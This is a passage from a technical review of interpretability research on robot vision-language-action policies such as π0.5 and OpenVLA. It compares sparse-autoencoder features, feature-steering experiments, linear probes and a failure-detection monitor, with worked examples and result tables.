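A feature with two onsets, coverage of 0.99, a peak of 1 and a run length of 0.1 has s = −4.20 + 3.78 + 1.78 + 0.52 − 0.04 = 1.84, so its probability of being general is about 0.86. A feature with one onset, coverage of 0.02, the same peak and a run length of 0.8 has s = −2.04 and a probability of about 0.11.

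The table gives the results of applying the classifiers to whole dictionaries. OpenVLA has no classifier of its own and uses the one for LIBERO.

| Policy and data | Features classified | General | Share memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 on LIBERO, four backbone layers | 7,175 | 188 | 97.4% |
| π0.5 on DROID, four backbone layers | 6,649 | 719 | 89.2% |
| OpenVLA on LIBERO-Goal, five layers | 9,389 | 42 | 99.6% |

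Swann and colleagues put more weight on the differences between rows than on the absolute shares. They see a clear pattern in which larger and more varied fine-tuning data produce more general features.

Swann and colleagues also tracked the features of π0.5 during fine-tuning on DROID. At layer 5 of the backbone, the median probability of a feature being general was 0.190 after 10,000 training steps, 0.181 after 30,000, 0.179 after 60,000 and 0.181 after 90,000. It was 0.206 in a model trained with knowledge insulation, which stops the action expert's training signal from changing the backbone during fine-tuning. These differences are tiny, and the insulated model comes from a separate training run, so other differences between the runs could be responsible. They describe the results as only weak evidence that such statistics could track a policy's generality during training.

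### What the classifier measures

In leave-one-out cross-validation, researchers fit the classifier to 29 of the 30 labelled features, predict the label of the remaining one, and repeat this for each feature. The LIBERO classifier got all 30 right and the DROID classifier got 29. This is weak evidence that the classifier recognises generality, because the labellers had partly relied on the same statistics that the classifier uses. They labelled a feature general only if its onset count, activation and coverage indicated that it was active across much of the dataset, and memorised only if it had sustained activity within an episode, which run length measures. They also left out ambiguous features, so the test covered only clear cases.

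The labelled sample is also too small to confirm that the classifier found general features. The LIBERO classifier called 2.6% of features general, but it could have reached that figure just by misclassifying 3% of memorised features. It classified all 15 memorised examples correctly, but 15 is too few to rule out a 3% error rate.

Swann and colleagues think they have undercounted general features. For example, F1939 is active in 73% of LIBERO episodes, always within the first 20 time steps, whatever the task or scene. It appears to mark the arm's starting position. But it has only one onset per episode, so the classifier gives it a probability of about 0.27 of being general and labels it memorised. F1381, the DROID feature for lids, is also labelled memorised, because it switches on once and stays on, and because lids appear in few episodes.

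The LIBERO formula makes this kind of error almost inevitable. A feature that switches on once in every episode has s = −4.20 + 1.89 + 1.80 = −0.51 before the two smaller terms are added. It can reach a 0.5 probability of being general only if its average peak is about 1, and the peaks reported for F1939 and F1381 are 0.037 and 0.065. (Both peaks are below the onset threshold of 0.1, yet both features have an onset count of 1, so the threshold must apply to a rescaled strength or the count must have a minimum of 1.) The opposite error is also possible, since a feature that appears in only 2% of episodes but switches on three times in each gets a probability of about 0.82. Swann and colleagues say that onset count and coverage contribute almost equally on LIBERO because their coefficients are similar. But coverage can't exceed 1, while onset counts can be much higher, so the classifier mostly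 measures whether a feature switches on repeatedly.

High coverage doesn't guarantee generality either. All ten tasks in the Spatial suite share one base scene, and the suite supplies 432 of the 1,693 LIBERO episodes. A feature that responds only to the look of that scene would have 26% coverage, within the 20 to 90% range that Swann and colleagues give as typical of general features.

The comparison between datasets has problems of its own. The DROID classifier has different coefficients:

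s = −1.78 + 0.74o + 2.36c + 0.35a − 1.04r

With F1939's statistics, this formula gives a probability of 0.64, so the same feature would count as general. Some of the gap between 97.4% and 89.2% may therefore reflect a different standard. Swann and colleagues chose a separate standard deliberately because wide coverage means more in a varied dataset, but this makes the two percentages hard to compare.

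The size of the dictionaries relative to their training data may also matter. Each has about 2,048 entries per layer, learned from 1,693 episodes for LIBERO, 2,000 for DROID and only 428 for OpenVLA. With nearly five entries per episode, the OpenVLA autoencoder can use entries for single episodes, which lowers its reconstruction error because neighbouring frames look so alike. The memorised share rises with the number of entries per episode, but three cases can't establish the cause, and the OpenVLA case also uses a different policy from the others. Still, the pattern that Swann and colleagues attribute to fine-tuning could come partly from the dictionaries' training data.

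### Is averaging to blame?

Ahmed and colleagues argue that the high memorised share depends on two choices: averaging the activations of all tokens into one vector, and naming features without testing the names on other episodes. They say a dictionary yields many general features when tokens are kept separate and names are tested. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers* also criticises the averaging, as well as the small amounts of data used for other earlier robot dictionaries (500,000 action-token activations each for Grant and colleagues, and a few hundred rollouts each for Jin and colleagues). It makes these criticisms to justify a stronger baseline, not to explain the memorised share.

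Swann and colleagues confirm in their appendix that their main results use averaged activations, and averaging could raise the share of features that are memorised. A bowl that covers ten of 768 image patches makes up little more than 1% of the average. Most of the rest comes from the table and background, which hardly change during an episode. Training an autoencoder on such averages therefore probably favours features for whole scenes.

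Untested names are a less convincing explanation. The classifier uses four statistics and no names, so a wrong name can't directly cause it to classify a feature as memorised. Names could affect the classification only through the 30 hand labels.

When Swann and colleagues tried finer activations, they found signs of generality in fewer than ten features per layer. This is some evidence that averaging is not the main cause, but their trial still averaged the patches within each image.

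Other choices can greatly change the share. *Beyond Task Success* (Mai, Zhu and Do, 2026) compared VLAs with policies that also predict future observations. It used the same four statistics and added three that measure how a feature relates to future activations and actions. Its classifier sorts features into memorised, reactive (responding to what is happening now) and predictive (carrying information about what comes next). In cross-validation on 222 labelled LIBERO features, the classifier was right 90.5% of the time, though the labellers had again seen the statistics.

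| π0.5 features, from *Beyond Task Success* | LIBERO | RoboTwin |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised, from current visual activations | 64.1% | 95.5% |
| Memorised, from action activations | 44.4% | 19.6% |

Mai and colleagues also gave their autoencoders one vector per time step, yet their LIBERO share for visual activations is a third lower than the 97.4% Swann and colleagues found in the backbone. Mai and colleagues used activations from the last or nearly the last layer, recorded them during the policy's own rollouts, and trained wider dictionaries, so the difference cannot be attributed to any one of these changes. The action figures cover only 242 and 168 active features. The share ranges from 20% to 96% within one family of policies, so it is not a stable property of that family.

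### Two meanings of "general"

Ahmed and colleagues also measure something different from Swann and colleagues. The classifier measures how widely and how often a feature is active, whether or not anyone can say what it means. The naming rule tests whether a concept is true when the feature fires in new episodes, and a feature can pass after firing in only five of them.

A feature can therefore be memorised by one measure and general by the other. For OpenVLA, the held-out set includes 72 episodes per suite in which familiar tasks start from new arrangements (nine tasks with eight arrangements each). If a feature fired once in each of five of these episodes, always just before the gripper closed and for long enough to meet the minimum number of firings, its name could hold. But the LIBERO classifier would give it a probability of about 0.10 of being general, because it has one onset per episode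 and a coverage of 7%. Conversely, a feature that switches on twice in every episode would count as general but get no name if no concept on the list matched it.

The results for OpenVLA don't conflict much either. Features whose names held up when tested make up at most about 0.4% of the dictionary, and Swann and colleagues classed 0.4% of theirs as general. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because the tests and dictionary sizes differ so much. But 0.4% of a 16,384-entry dictionary is about 66 features, so there can be many general features even when almost all features are memorised.

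Named features are more common in π0.5. Ahmed and colleagues' failure monitor for it uses 4,425 named features, or 12% of the 36,864 dictionary entries. These features were named using the first set of frames. They cover only 31 concepts, so many are near-duplicates.

New episodes can still take place in familiar scenes. The tenth task that Ahmed and colleagues held out for OpenVLA came from the same suite as the other nine, and in the Spatial and Object suites all ten tasks share a base scene. On the physical robot, the held-out attempts repeated the same two tasks in front of the same camera. Feature names that hold in these tests are consistent, but that is little evidence that they would hold in another kitchen.

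To settle the dispute over averaging, researchers could train an averaged and a per-token dictionary on the same layer of the same policy, with the same episodes and number of entries, and apply both measures to each. None of these groups reports this comparison. Researchers would have to count onsets carefully, because a per-token feature has nearly 800 chances to be active at each time step, which would raise its coverage even if it represented nothing more general.

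### Object or location

Even a feature that fires every time the robot grasps a bowl may represent the bowl's usual location instead. In LIBERO demonstrations of a given task, the bowl starts in almost the same place each time, so an autoencoder can reconstruct the frames equally well with a feature for either. This problem is serious for features that people name after one object, but less so for F1129 and the other broad features, which fire across about 20 scenes with objects in different places.

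Grant and colleagues argue that steering a single feature cannot show whether features are general or memorised, so they replaced whole activations. They recorded the activations from a successful rollout of task A, then ran the policy on task B in a different scene. At every time step, they overwrote the activations in layers 16 and 17 of π0.5's action expert, at all 50 action positions, with those from task A. They reasoned that if the activations meant something like "pick up the cup", the policy would apply that instruction to the new scene, whereas if they represented a path, the arm would repeat it.

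π0.5 followed the injected task's path 99.6% of the time over 1,968 episodes, and it completed task B in only 2.6% of them. The measure compares the direction of each action with the actions for A and for B, and leaves out steps where the two similarities are within 0.05 of each other. Random changes of the same size had only a chance-level effect. SmolVLA, a smaller model that mixes its backbone and expert differently, followed the injected task's path 52.1% of the time overall, with 78.6% for injections into the expert and 25.6% for injections into the backbone.

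They repeated the experiment with a fine-tuned π0.5 on a physical UR10e arm, using two tasks, putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking blocks. With the block-stacking activations injected, the arm stacked blocks in 26 of 26 trials despite an instruction to move the toy. With the toy activations injected and an instruction to stack blocks, it followed the injected task in 18 of 26. It never did so without injection. They then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from where it had been during the recording. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the recorded position and closed its hand there, on the wrong block or on nothing.

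Grant and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned VLAs learn movements bound to absolute positions in the workspace. The experiment shows that late activations in the expert specify a location, but it is much weaker evidence that the policy memorised that location. Layers 16 and 17 are the last two of the expert's 18, so the network has nearly finished computing the movement. A perfectly general policy would locate the bowl and represent a movement to that place in its last layers. Copying those activations into another scene would also send its arm to the old place.

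The arm's behaviour without injection supports this reading. When Grant and colleagues moved the object and left the activations alone, the policy went to the object's new position. Ahmed and colleagues chose four simulated tasks on which π0.5 was very accurate, and it succeeded in 280 of 400 attempts with objects displaced by up to 12 or 13 cm and rotated by up to 45 degrees. But Grant and colleagues cite a robustness benchmark on which OpenVLA and π0 failed every LIBERO task after small changes in object position, and π0.5 succeeded at most 38% of the time. So π0.5 can adjust to a moved object, though not reliably, and injection into the last layers can't show when it does.

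The injection also doesn't test the grasp features that Swann and colleagues found, which come from layer 5 of the backbone. The results for SmolVLA suggest that backbone and expert activations have different roles. Grant and colleagues found that when the instruction was missing, editing the backbone at the instruction's positions could restore the choice of goal in four of five models. For example, a backbone feature might represent the bowl while the expert's activations represent where to reach.

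To separate the two readings, researchers would have to vary the object and its position independently and record the feature while the policy runs without injection. The table gives the predictions for a feature that people have named "grasping the bowl".

| What the gripper closes on | Feature represents the bowl | Feature represents the location |
|---|---|---|
| The bowl, in its usual place | on | on |
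| The bowl, 15 cm away | on | off |
| Another object, in the bowl's usual place | off | on |
| Nothing, in the bowl's usual place | off | on |

Ordinary demonstrations provide almost no cases outside the first row. Ahmed and colleagues provided cases for the second row by testing π0.5 on displaced layouts. Names for 26 to 36 state concepts per task held up on layouts they had not used to choose the names. This is the best evidence so far that some features follow the objects and not just their usual positions. The tests did not include swapping other objects into the same places. A further test would be to strengthen the feature while the bowl stands somewhere new and see whether the hand goes to the bowl or to its old position. Editing an early layer would ensure that the policy still has to compute the movement.

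## Does editing a feature change behaviour as its name predicts?

A feature that fires whenever the gripper is about to close may help cause the closing, or may only accompany it. Recordings can't show which is true, so researchers change the feature's strength while the policy runs and see what the robot does. How much the result supports the feature's name depends on how they edit the feature, what they measure and what they compare the result with.

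### Three kinds of edit

Let x be an activation, d the feature's direction (of length 1) and z the feature's current strength. Researchers use three edits:

- *Adding* a fixed amount α of the direction: x′ = x + αd
- *Scaling* the current strength by a factor α: x′ = x + (α − 1)zd
- *Clamping* the strength to a set value c: x′ = x + (c − z)d

The table shows how far each edit moves the activation along d, for a feature whose highest recorded strength is 10.

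| Edit | Feature at strength 2 | Feature off |
|---|---|---|
| Add 3 | +3 | +3 |
| Scale by 1.5 | +1 | 0 |
| Scale by 0 (removal) | −2 | 0 |
| Clamp to 15 | +13 | +15 |

Swann and colleagues edit features by adding, Jin and colleagues and Grant and colleagues by scaling, and Ahmed and colleagues by clamping to 1.5 times the highest strength recorded while training the dictionary. Grant and colleagues point out that scaling cannot switch on a feature that is off, while adding can. Scaling also changes the activation more when the feature is already strong, so removing a strong feature disturbs the activation more than removing a weak one. Clamping as high as Ahmed and colleagues do takes the feature outside its normal range, where the policy may react in ways it otherwise never would.

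All three formulas leave the rest of the activation unchanged. This matters because replacing an activation with the dictionary's reconstruction can break a policy even when no feature is edited. When Jin and colleagues did this to OpenVLA, success fell from 68.0% to zero at layers 0 and 16, and to 34.8% at the last layer, although the dictionaries captured at least 91% of the variance. Under the same test, π0.5's success rate stayed above 95% at every layer they tried. In OpenVLA, testing an edit on top of the full reconstruction would therefore mostly measure the dictionary's errors.

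### Hovering over the object and skipping the grasp

Swann and colleagues steered with two features from layer 5 of π0.5's backbone, F128 ("pre-grasp alignment") and F1902 ("transport"). They added the feature's direction at every token position, from the tenth time step to the end of the rollout.

Editing F128 made the arm approach the object but hover above it instead of picking it up. This happened in all three LIBERO tasks tested: moving a bowl from a drawer to a plate, turning on a stove and putting a moka pot on it, and putting alphabet soup in a basket. Editing F1902 made the arm skip the grasp and go straight to the destination in the bowl and soup tasks and in a third task, putting a mug on a plate. In the soup task, the arm ran into the basket and pushed it aside.

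Swann and colleagues present these results as trajectory plots and videos and do not count outcomes, so the results don't show how reliably the effects occur. They also did not compare the two features with random ones on these tasks, and steered with random features only to find which layers move the arm most. The missing comparison matters most for F128, because they observe that the policy generally keeps approaching relevant objects even under strong steering. Any disturbance that prevented the grasp might therefore make the arm hover in the same way. F1902's effect is harder to explain this way, and the two features had different effects on the two tasks where both were tested.

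A feature's name can also fit more than one behaviour. If strengthening F128 makes the policy act as though the hand is already above the object, the arm should go down and grasp. If it makes the policy seek or hold that position, the arm should hover. Swann and colleagues call hovering fully consistent with their interpretation, but they could perhaps have said the same of an early grasp. A stricter test would specify the expected behaviour before the rollout.

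These were also two of the more successful features. Swann and colleagues report that many features with clean activity patterns had weak or unpredictable effects when steered, but they don't say how many features they tried. They suggest that later layers may transform the edit in complicated ways, or that the features predict behaviour without causing it. Steering with memorised features sometimes pushed the arm in one direction and sometimes seemed to replay a memorised movement. Their March 2026 paper includes no tests on a physical robot, but Grant and colleagues write that Swann and colleagues have also steered which object π0.5 chose on DROID hardware when the instruction was empty.

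### Why a fall in success doesn't identify a feature

Counting successes after removing a feature is easier than watching for hovering, but it is a poor test of what the feature represents. A robot has to find the bowl, reach it, close the gripper, carry the bowl and let go, and disrupting any of these steps makes the task fail. If success falls from 97% to zero, the feature could have represented the bowl, the timing of the grasp or something that keeps the arm steady. The fall shows only that the policy depends on the feature, or at least can't tolerate its removal.

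Jin and colleagues removed features one at a time on all four LIBERO suites. They compared features whose activity changes at events in the hand's path with the features strongest over the whole task and with random active features. The table gives average success rates for five features per ranking in OpenVLA and three in π0.5.

| Part of the policy | No edit | Event-ranked | Strongest over the task | Random |
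|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 5 | 96.8% | 96.0% | 96.7% | 96.3% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 0 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 95.7% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 5 | 96.4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 73.0% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 17 | 96.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% | 89.3% |

In OpenVLA, removing an event-ranked feature lowered performance by 19.2 percentage points on average, while removing random features did not lower it. The size of the edit probably doesn't explain this difference, because removing the strongest features should be a larger disturbance on average, yet it lowered performance by only 4.5 points. The timing of a feature's activity therefore helps identify features that OpenVLA needs.

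Edits to the action expert provide no such evidence about timing. Success collapsed whichever activity-based ranking was used to choose the features, and the random features that did less harm were probably weaker to begin with. Jin and colleagues interpret the collapse as broad sensitivity to edits, and some of it builds up over the rollout. In a test on twelve tasks, from starting positions where the unedited policy succeeds, the success rate was 16.7% when an event-ranked feature was removed throughout, 71.1% when it was removed only for the last 30 steps before the expected completion, and 91.7% when a random feature was removed for those 30 steps.

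Jin and colleagues also compared a dictionary feature with other directions. They reduced the feature to 60% of its strength and moved the activation the same distance along each alternative. In π0.5's action expert, success fell from 99.0% to 77.0% with the dictionary feature, 79.5% with a principal component, 83.0% with a single coordinate and 89.0% with a direction chosen from a random set. The dictionary feature lowered success the most, but its difference from the principal component is within the margin of error. Random directions are easier to beat, probably because few of them lie where the activations normally vary. In OpenVLA, none of these edits had a clear effect, so the test can't show whether its dictionary features affect behaviour more than other directions do.

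### When removing a feature does nothing

A feature can also matter even if removing it doesn't lower success. Suppose the gripper closes when the combined strength of two features is above 1, and each has a strength of 1.5. Removing either one leaves 1.5, so the gripper still closes, but removing both prevents it from closing.

When Grant and colleagues removed single features linked to a concept, they found no effect on success in 28% of combinations of concept and task for SmolVLA, 54% for π0.5, 59% for GR00T N1.5 (a VLA for humanoid robots), 82% for X-VLA (a VLA trained for several kinds of robot) and 92% for OpenVLA-OFT. They interpret this as redundancy, with each concept spread over several features.

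Redundancy is plausible but not the only explanation. The feature might have little to do with the concept, since Grant and colleagues choose features by comparing tasks with and without the concept, or the task might not need the concept. Task success is also a coarse measure of behaviour. In OpenVLA, Jin and colleagues found that even when the robot completed the task both with and without the edit, removing event-ranked features shifted the hand's path by 4.5 cm on average, compared with 1.8 cm for random features.

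Removing several features at once tests redundancy better than removing one. Jin and colleagues found that removing a single feature from π0.5's backbone had little effect, but removing 16 random active features at layer 0 cut success on LIBERO-Goal from 97.8% to 8.0%. Removing 16 features at layer 16 had almost no effect, probably because the action expert has few layers left that the change can influence. At layer 0, then, the policy tolerates small losses but not large ones. To show that a particular concept is redundant, researchers would have to remove all the features named for it and compare the result with removing the same number of other features of similar strength.

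### Lifting a bowl higher

Besides success, Jin and colleagues measured how high the arm lifts a bowl before placing it. On each of two tasks, they scaled six features in layer 5 of π0.5's action expert, three chosen by ranking and three at random. On one task, scaling feature 948 to 1.5 times its normal strength raised the average lift by 6.1 cm, and all 30 trials succeeded. On the other, feature 846 raised it by 7.2 cm, and all 20 trials succeeded.

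These edits change how the robot does a task without ruining it, which removing a feature rarely shows. But feature 948 was one of the random features, so no ranking was needed to find it. No one had named either feature "lift height" beforehand. Jin and colleagues picked the two out of the twelve because they raised the bowl, and features picked this way tend to look better than they are.

The researchers later tested features on new starting positions, and the effects were smaller. With feature 21 at 1.5 times its strength, the bowl went 0.9 cm higher than without an edit and 2.2 cm higher than with a random feature scaled by the same factor. At twice its strength, the bowl went only 0.6 cm higher than without an edit. Editing another feature raised a milk carton higher than leaving the policy unedited, but no higher than editing a random feature, so the edit would have looked successful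 without the random comparison.

Jin and colleagues then gave π0.5 an unrelated instruction and found that amplifying feature 21 did not produce the lift by itself. Scaling is a poor test of this, however, because it has no effect while the feature is off. Adding to the feature's activation or clamping it would test more fairly whether the feature can start a lift.

Jin and colleagues' trial on a physical robot had a similar limit. A π0.5 model fine-tuned for a Mobile ALOHA arm had to approach either red or yellow chips on command. At the action expert's last layer, suppressing a selected feature more strongly left the hand farther from the chips named in the instruction. Results at earlier layers were noisier. The edit could have disrupted the choice of colour or only the arm's aim, and the researchers leave reliable control over which colour it approaches to future work. They kept the edits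 small because strong ones had destabilised the arm in simulation, and an unstable physical arm could have injured someone nearby.

### Moving OpenVLA's arm in a named direction

Ahmed and colleagues ran the strictest of these tests. They clamped features named for an upcoming movement, such as "move up", and measured the share of steps on which the action went in the named direction. They used a task held out from both dictionary training and feature naming, with six to eight starting positions per LIBERO suite.

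Clamping a concept's feature raised the share from at most 0.25 to at least 0.92 for 12 of 14 concepts. For eleven of those twelve (the other is a rotation), the arm moved within twenty steps to a point 5 to 22 cm along the named axis from where it would otherwise have been. Neither clamping other active features to the same multiple of their maximum nor pushing equally far in a random direction raised the share by more than 0.08. The table gives two of the twelve successes and both exceptions.

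| Suite and concept | No clamp | Named feature | Other features | Random direction | Sum of named features | Probe direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, up | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Spatial, −x | 0.08 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.97 |
| Spatial, down | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Object, down | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The exceptions are both downward movements. A single feature had only a moderate effect, but the combined direction of all the features named "move down" worked every time, as one would expect if the concept is spread over several features. Combining features can also make the result worse. For movement in the −x direction on the Spatial suite, a single feature worked almost perfectly, but the combined direction hardly worked.

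On the 12 successful concepts, a single dictionary feature steered about as well as a direction fitted to labels. This is strong evidence that OpenVLA acts through these features. But the 14 concepts cover only seven movements, because several recur across suites, and they include no grasps or objects. Some of the clamped features may also lack a name that passed the held-out test, because where no name had passed, Ahmed and colleagues used the feature that best matched the concept, provided its precision was above one half.

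### Why π0.5's arm moves the opposite way

In the same test on π0.5, clamping one feature had the opposite effect to the one its name predicted. The feature, in layer 11 of the action expert, was named for movement along +x, but clamping it lowered the share of steps in that direction from 0.36 to 0.06. With random features, the share was 0.48.

A feature can predict a movement even though strengthening the feature reduces that movement. Suppose the movement along x equals 2p − q, where p and q are the strengths of two features that normally rise and fall together. When both are 1, the movement is 1, and when both are 3, it is 3. In recordings, q predicts the movement perfectly, so it would be named "+x". But if a researcher clamps q to 5 while p stays at 1, the movement becomes 2 − 5 = −3.

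To check whether the autoencoder had caused the reversal, Ahmed and colleagues calculated the gradient of the action with respect to the activation, which gives the direction that increases a movement fastest. They compared it with nine named features, four combined directions and four supervised probes. All 17 pointed partly against the gradient, with cosines between −0.08 and −0.26. Two random directions in a space of 1,024 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so these results are unlikely to be chance, even though the directions overlap with one another. Because the supervised probes also point against the gradient, the reversal comes from how π0.5 represents its decisions, not from the autoencoder.

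The features that do push towards +x would fail the naming test. Of the 20 features most aligned with the gradient, 14 were labelled −x, with precision of only 0.04 to 0.37. Clamping one of them raised the share of steps along +x from 0.36 to 1.00, compared with 0.22 for random features. The arm then kept moving that way, and task success fell from 100% to 0%. Predicting π0.5's next movement therefore calls for different features than changing it.

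Ahmed and colleagues do not identify a mechanism, but flow matching suggests one. The action expert repeatedly adjusts a partly finished action x(τ) towards a final action A. From the formulas for flow matching, the velocity it has to predict is

v = (A − x(τ)) / (1 − τ)

The partly finished action has a minus sign in the velocity formula. Suppose the final movement should be 4 cm, the current value is 3 cm and τ is 0.5. The correct velocity is (4 − 3)/0.5 = 2. If an edit makes the network treat the current value as 5 cm, it will predict (4 − 5)/0.5 = −2 and move the action back. A feature that tracks the current value would therefore predict the final movement well, especially in the last steps, but strengthening it would reduce that movement. Researchers could test this by clamping the feature at one denoising step at a time, or by measuring whether it follows the current value, x(τ), or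 the final movement, A, when the two differ.

The reversal probably doesn't occur everywhere in π0.5. Buurmeijer and colleagues used probe directions to hold its gripper open or closed, and Jin and colleagues raised bowls by strengthening features in an earlier layer of the action expert. Researchers therefore have to measure the sign of an edit's effect at the layer they edit, rather than infer it from the feature's name.

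### What would justify a name

The studies differ in their comparisons as well as in their edits.

| Test | Compared with other features | Compared with directions of equal size | Tasks | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swann and colleagues, F128 and F1902 | no | no | three for each feature | plots and videos |
| Jin and colleagues, removal | yes | in a separate test | four suites, with an off-target test | success |
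| Jin and colleagues, feature 21 | yes | no | one, plus an unrelated instruction | height of lift |
| Ahmed and colleagues, OpenVLA | yes | yes | one held-out task per suite | direction of movement |

Editing other features for comparison shows whether the choice of feature matters. But scaling two features by the same factor can produce edits of very different sizes, so researchers also need comparison edits of equal size along other directions. Those directions should include principal components or other dictionary features, because random directions are a weak baseline.

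Suppressing a feature on other tasks tests how widely its effect applies. Jin and colleagues chose 30 event-ranked features for each policy and suppressed each one on the task used to select it and on a different task. OpenVLA's success fell by 17.8 points on the original tasks and 17.3 on the others. For π0.5's action expert, the falls were 24.0 and 26.9 points. This is evidence against the features being specific to one task. They could represent grasping, which all the tasks require, or suppressing them could disrupt any movement. Suppressing a feature named "grasp" should affect every task with a grasp, but suppressing one named "bowl" should have little effect when there is no bowl.

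A name is justified as describing what a feature does when it passes several of these tests together. Researchers should decide on the name and the behaviour it predicts before they run the edits. Strengthening the feature should then produce that behaviour more often than strengthening other features or moving the activations equally far in other directions, and weakening it should have the opposite effect. The effect should appear in new scenes where the concept applies, and unrelated behaviour should change little.

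Ahmed and colleagues' twelve OpenVLA concepts come closest to meeting this standard. The tests include the right comparisons and a specific prediction, but the published results cover only strengthening the concepts, and they report movement along the named axis without showing how much else changed. In π0.5, the reversed feature can justifiably be called "predicts +x" but not "moves the arm towards +x".

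For F128, a convincing test would start with a written definition of hovering, such as staying within a few centimetres above the object for two seconds without closing the gripper. The researchers would edit F128, other backbone features and principal components by the same amount, and people who don't know which edit was used would score the rollouts. The researchers would also weaken F128 and check whether the arm starts its grasp from the wrong position.

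## What unlabelled features add to supervised probes

If a researcher has labels for a concept such as "gripper closing", a linear probe is the simpler way to read or steer it. Training a sparse autoencoder is therefore worthwhile only if it reveals concepts that nobody had labelled or outperforms probes on labelled ones.

| | Linear probe | Dictionary of features |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Before training, for every concept | After training, to name and test features |
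| Concepts nobody foresaw | Cannot find them | May contain them, if somebody notices |
| Ground truth | Labels on held-out episodes | None until somebody proposes a name |
| Steering | Can bring the probe's estimate to a chosen value | Pushes along a fixed direction, with a strength that somebody has to choose |
| Computing cost | Small, but each concept needs its own probe | Large, but one dictionary per layer serves many concepts |
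| Typical failure | Reads information that the policy doesn't use | Has no clear feature for the concept, or has one with a misleading name |

Supervised probes need much less training data than sparse autoencoders. Buurmeijer and colleagues fitted the probes for their closed-loop tests on 50 rollouts of the unmodified policy. Ahmed and colleagues trained each OpenVLA dictionary on three to four million activations, and *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers* used about 50 million for each layer. Steering with Buurmeijer and colleagues' probes adds about 1% to the running time, and it was enough to make a physical arm take a mug by its handle more often and choose a banana over a metal fork.

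Researchers who use each method regard the two as complementary. Buurmeijer and colleagues value having known answers to score against, while Swann and colleagues value finding patterns that nobody specified. Swann and colleagues also suggest using dictionaries to detect memorisation during training, or to warn at run time that a policy is relying on a memorised movement, but they have built neither tool.

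Mai and colleagues give another reason for training dictionaries, which is that probes alone don't provide a reusable set of features for comparing different policies. A dictionary only partly solves this, because each policy still gets its own. Mai and colleagues therefore compare how many features of each type the policies have, without matching individual features.

### Concepts that both methods can find

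Ahmed and colleagues applied both methods to the same layer of π0.5 on their physical robot, using the same labels. On held-out attempts, the probes could read every concept on the list. Their median AUROC in the backbone was 0.998 on the stove task and 0.992 on the cup task. (AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a true case above a false one, so guessing gives 0.5.) The dictionary had features with lasting names for only 14 concepts on the stove task and 6 on the cup task.

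These scores aren't directly comparable. A probe combines all 2,048 coordinates of the activation, while a name requires a single feature whose concept is present at least 90% of the time it fires. A probe with an AUROC of 0.99 may fall well short of that precision. For example, it could detect 95% of the frames where the concept is present and wrongly flag 5% of the rest. If the concept is present in one frame out of a hundred, about five in six of the probe's detections would be wrong.

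The gap was smaller in simulation. Ahmed and colleagues listed 70 decisions about individual steps of π0.5's upcoming movement, such as whether the arm will go up at the third step. Each decision had a dictionary feature whose precision held up on new layouts, and a probe could decode each one with an AUROC of at least 0.994.

The two methods also steered OpenVLA in a known direction about equally well, but Ahmed and colleagues needed labels to pick the dictionary feature, so using the dictionary saved no labelling.

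Probes can also show where a dictionary is worth training. In the backbone of LingBot-VLA, a probe recovered only 7 of 21 concepts, so Ahmed and colleagues didn't train a dictionary there.

### An alarm built from named features

To detect failing rollouts, Ahmed and colleagues' MIND system records five numbers for every named feature at each time step:

- whether the feature is on,
- the share of the last 4, 16 and 64 frames in which it was on (three numbers),
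- how often it switched on or off during the last 16 frames.

These numbers form a vector z, and the basic version of the alarm computes a weighted sum:

s = w · z + w₀

The alarm goes off when s stays above a threshold for three frames in a row. Without the last four numbers, which describe the history, AUROC on OpenVLA fell from 0.89 to 0.81 on the Object suite and from 0.92 to 0.79 on Goal.

Ahmed and colleagues learn the dictionary without labels, but to fit the weights w they need rollouts labelled as successes or failures and the time at which each failure began. They set the start of a failure at the last time the robot dropped the object, or the time by which 90% of successful rollouts had reached the stage that this one never reached, whichever comes first. They label frames after that point as failing and frames from successful rollouts as normal. They leave out the earlier frames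 of failed rollouts, in which the policy may still have been doing everything right.

For comparison, they used the same labels to train a monitor on the full activation and its running averages. The table gives AUROC and, in brackets, the share of successful rollouts that set off a false alarm.

| Policy and task | Full activation | Named features |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 1.00 (2%) | 1.00 (3%) |
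| OpenVLA, Object | 0.91 (7%) | 0.89 (5%) |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 0.92 (7%) | 0.92 (5%) |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.60 (4%) | 0.58 (4%) |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.63 (3%) | 0.72 (2%) |
| π0.5 on LIBERO | 0.988 (6%) | 0.991 (3%) |
| π0.5 on a physical robot, stove | 0.74 (13%) | 0.70 (13%) |
| π0.5 on a physical robot, cups | 0.61 (13%) | 0.60 (0%) |

On LIBERO, the π0.5 monitor with named features caught 99% of failures, and the other monitor caught 95%. The monitor with named features also typically raised its alarm 10 steps after the failure began, instead of 25. The two had equal AUROCs, and the difference in false alarms was small, with three instead of five in 88 successful rollouts. The more useful finding is that Ahmed and colleagues could discard all the unnamed features and lose almost no accuracy.

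The results on the physical robot are weak. For both monitors, the confidence intervals include chance performance. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the recordings, because the operator stopped the arm about two seconds after something went wrong, and only 9 to 14% of the frames in a failed attempt show the failure, compared with about 65% in OpenVLA's failed rollouts. To check whether the small number of attempts was the cause, they cut OpenVLA's training data to the same size, and the median AUROC was still 0.86 or higher.

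They also tested a list of variants fixed in advance. The best one on the stove task reached 0.84, and a different one was best on the cups, at 0.70. These figures are probably optimistic because each is the highest score from the list.

These results don't show that the alarm needs a dictionary. A monitor could instead use the outputs of linear probes for the same concepts, and every input would still have a name. Ahmed and colleagues don't report trying this. Bhardwaj and colleagues' probe for remaining time shows that a single probe can support a useful alarm without labelled failures.

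### Saying what went wrong

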